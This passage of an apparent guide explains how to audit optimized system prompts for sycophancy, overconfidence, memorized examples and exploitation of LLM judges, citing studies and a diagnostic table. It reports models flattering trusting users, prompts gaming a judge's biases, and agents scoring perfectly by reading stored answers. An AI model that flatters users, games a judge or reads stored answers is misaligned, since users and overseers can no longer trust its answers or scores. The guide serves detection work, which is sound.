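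Even a careful version of this test would miss some effects of the prompts GEPA wrote in Biddulph and Carroll's experiment, where the model agreed with trusting users and contradicted skeptical ones. An audit with only skeptical simulated users would make the model appear independent. The test therefore needs users with different histories and attitudes as well as different opinions.

A developer who finds more sycophancy can't assume that another instruction will fix it. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic, some became less so and others more so. Having the model consider what it would say if the user held the opposite view reduced sycophancy scores to near zero for most models, but pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further towards contradicting the user.

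### Comparing stated confidence with accuracy

An assistant that resists every user's opinion can still sound more confident than it should. To test for this, the auditor asks factual questions with known answers under both the original and optimized prompts, and has the model give the probability that each of its answers is right. Suppose accuracy is 76% under both prompts, but average stated confidence rises from 80% to 90%. The optimized prompt has made the model more overconfident, widening the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4 points to 14.

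A small average gap between stated confidence and accuracy isn't enough. A model that is right 76% of the time could give every answer a 76% probability and have no gap, but the reader wouldn't know which answers to double-check. The auditor should also calculate how often a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty shows why it helps to check both confidence and accuracy, since training raised one and lowered the other.

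Users usually see a model's confidence expressed in words rather than probabilities. An optimized prompt might leave the model's numerical estimates unchanged but lead it to write "It is well established that" instead of "I think". To detect this, the auditor could ask people who can't see the probabilities to rate how certain each answer sounds, then compare those ratings with the answers' accuracy. This works only for questions whose answers someone can check, so an assistant that is well calibrated on trivia may still be overconfident about a user's marriage.

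### Deleting the prompt one line at a time

If the new prompt fails one of these tests, deleting its lines one at a time can help locate the cause. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses this method to find which part of a prompt most affects an answer. In one arithmetic example, removing the instruction to convert units changed all five sampled answers, while removing an instruction to report a smaller number changed none. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) removes or restores whole sections of an optimized prompt and measures the effect on task scores.

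When auditors delete a line from an optimized prompt to test for reward hacking, they need to score the answers with both the optimizer's scorer and an independent measure of quality. Suppose deleting an instruction to open with standard legal terms lowers the optimizer's score from 8.2 to 7.6, while expert readers rate the answers 7.1 with or without it. In that case, the instruction was raising the optimizer's score without making the answers better for expert readers. If both scores fall, the instruction probably improves the answers.

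Reading the prompt is quicker but can mislead. Lumer and colleagues found that nearly half of GEPA's winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers. These answers seem to have added almost nothing, since the new prompt gained just 0.090 even on GEPA's training questions, so memorization doesn't seem to explain why the gain was 0.202 on the validation tasks but only 0.079 on the test. The researchers attribute the larger validation gain to choosing the best of several prompts on 24 tasks with a noisy judge.

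They also removed the memorized material and tested what was left on 100 new tasks. The original prompt scored 0.684, the shortened one 0.731 and the full one 0.767. They conclude that the shortened prompt recovered 57% of the improvement. But its advantage over the original had a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.106, so the test was too small to establish that the shortened prompt was better than the original.

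Deleting lines one at a time can miss harmful instructions. If two lines both tell the model to flatter the user, deleting either one may change nothing, so the auditor should also delete related lines together. In a prompt of 40 harmless lines, about two will appear to matter at the usual 5% level by luck, so any line that appears to matter needs a second test on new requests. Testing every line reduces the risk of missing one that looks innocent but causes trouble, like the instructions about jargon in Biddulph and Carroll's prompts. However, *SPLICE* shows that the effect of a line can depend on the text around it.

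### Scorers and readers that the optimizer never used

New requests and new judges catch different problems. Wahi points out that new requests can expose a prompt that has memorized its examples, but if the same biased judge grades the responses, a shortcut that exploits the judge's bias will still score well. A second judge can expose the shortcut unless it shares that bias.

Elganayni and colleagues tested this kind of transfer on questions from Swiss law exams. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), they optimized prompts for four models with one judge, then had another judge score the answers. The gains are in points out of 100:

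| Model answering | Optimized for Qwen3-32B: same judge | Other judge | Optimized for DeepSeek-V3: same judge | Other judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt still had some advantage with the other judge, so the gains weren't limited to one judge. The prompts written for DeepSeek-V3, the stricter judge, always gained less when Qwen scored them. The researchers found that these prompts often contained narrow rules from particular cases. No lawyers rated the answers, and the two judges might both give higher scores to the same confident, well-organized style.

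Human readers can help detect these losses if they compare the old and new answers in random order without knowing which is which. Their preferences are also biased, as the leaderboard votes showed, so it is better to have them use the answers for a task, such as finding an error in a contract. They should also see several answers together so they can notice repetition. The number of readers matters too, and in Lumer and colleagues' human check, only one author labelled the 48 citations.

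The average rating should come with a count of the answers that got worse. Mitra and Mahmud call the total number of changed results churn. On a set of 49 legal questions, optimization changed eight of one model's answers from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong, so churn was 17 even though the score fell by only one question. Some churn occurs even when nobody changes the prompt, so running the old prompt twice gives a baseline.

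The rule for accepting a prompt should be set before the results arrive. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of judges that check medical notes, an optimized prompt gained 5.2 points on the examples used to select it, but the gain disappeared on new data. The researchers had already decided to save a new prompt only if it won on new data, so they kept the old one.

Wahi's production system raises a warning whenever the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. It also includes canary cases, whose reference answers are deliberately wrong, so an honest system should fail them. A pass suggests that the answers have leaked. Wahi added these protections after agents with a true pass rate of 68% got a perfect score by reading stored answers.

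### Matching results to causes

Similar answers are not a problem in themselves, and a single result often has several explanations. The combinations below are more informative:

| Results after optimization | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers are more alike overall, but the correct ones are as varied as before | The model makes fewer mistakes, which is harmless |
| Correct or good answers are also more alike, and readers rate them no higher | The prompt has reduced useful variety |
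| Wording is more varied, but meanings are closer together | The model presents fewer ideas in more ways |
| Similarity returns to its old level once formatting is removed | The prompt has standardized the layout |
| The old classifier fails, but a newly trained one succeeds | The voice has changed and is still distinctive |
| A newly trained classifier does worse, with and without formatting | The assistant has become harder to tell from its competitors |
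| Different personas converge with an automated judge but not with an answer check | The judge favors a particular voice |
| Stated opinions reverse more answers, while irrelevant sentences have the same effect as before | The model has become more sycophantic |
| Confidence and accuracy rise by the same amount | The model knows more, or uses what it knows better |
| Confidence rises and accuracy does not | The model has become more overconfident |
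| The score rises on the optimizer's examples but not on new requests | The prompt has memorized its examples or was a lucky choice |
| The optimizer's judge gives higher scores on new requests, but other judges and readers do not | The prompt exploits that judge |
| Readers and unseen judges prefer the new answers, which are also more alike | The improvement is real, and the developer has to decide whether it is worth the lost variety |
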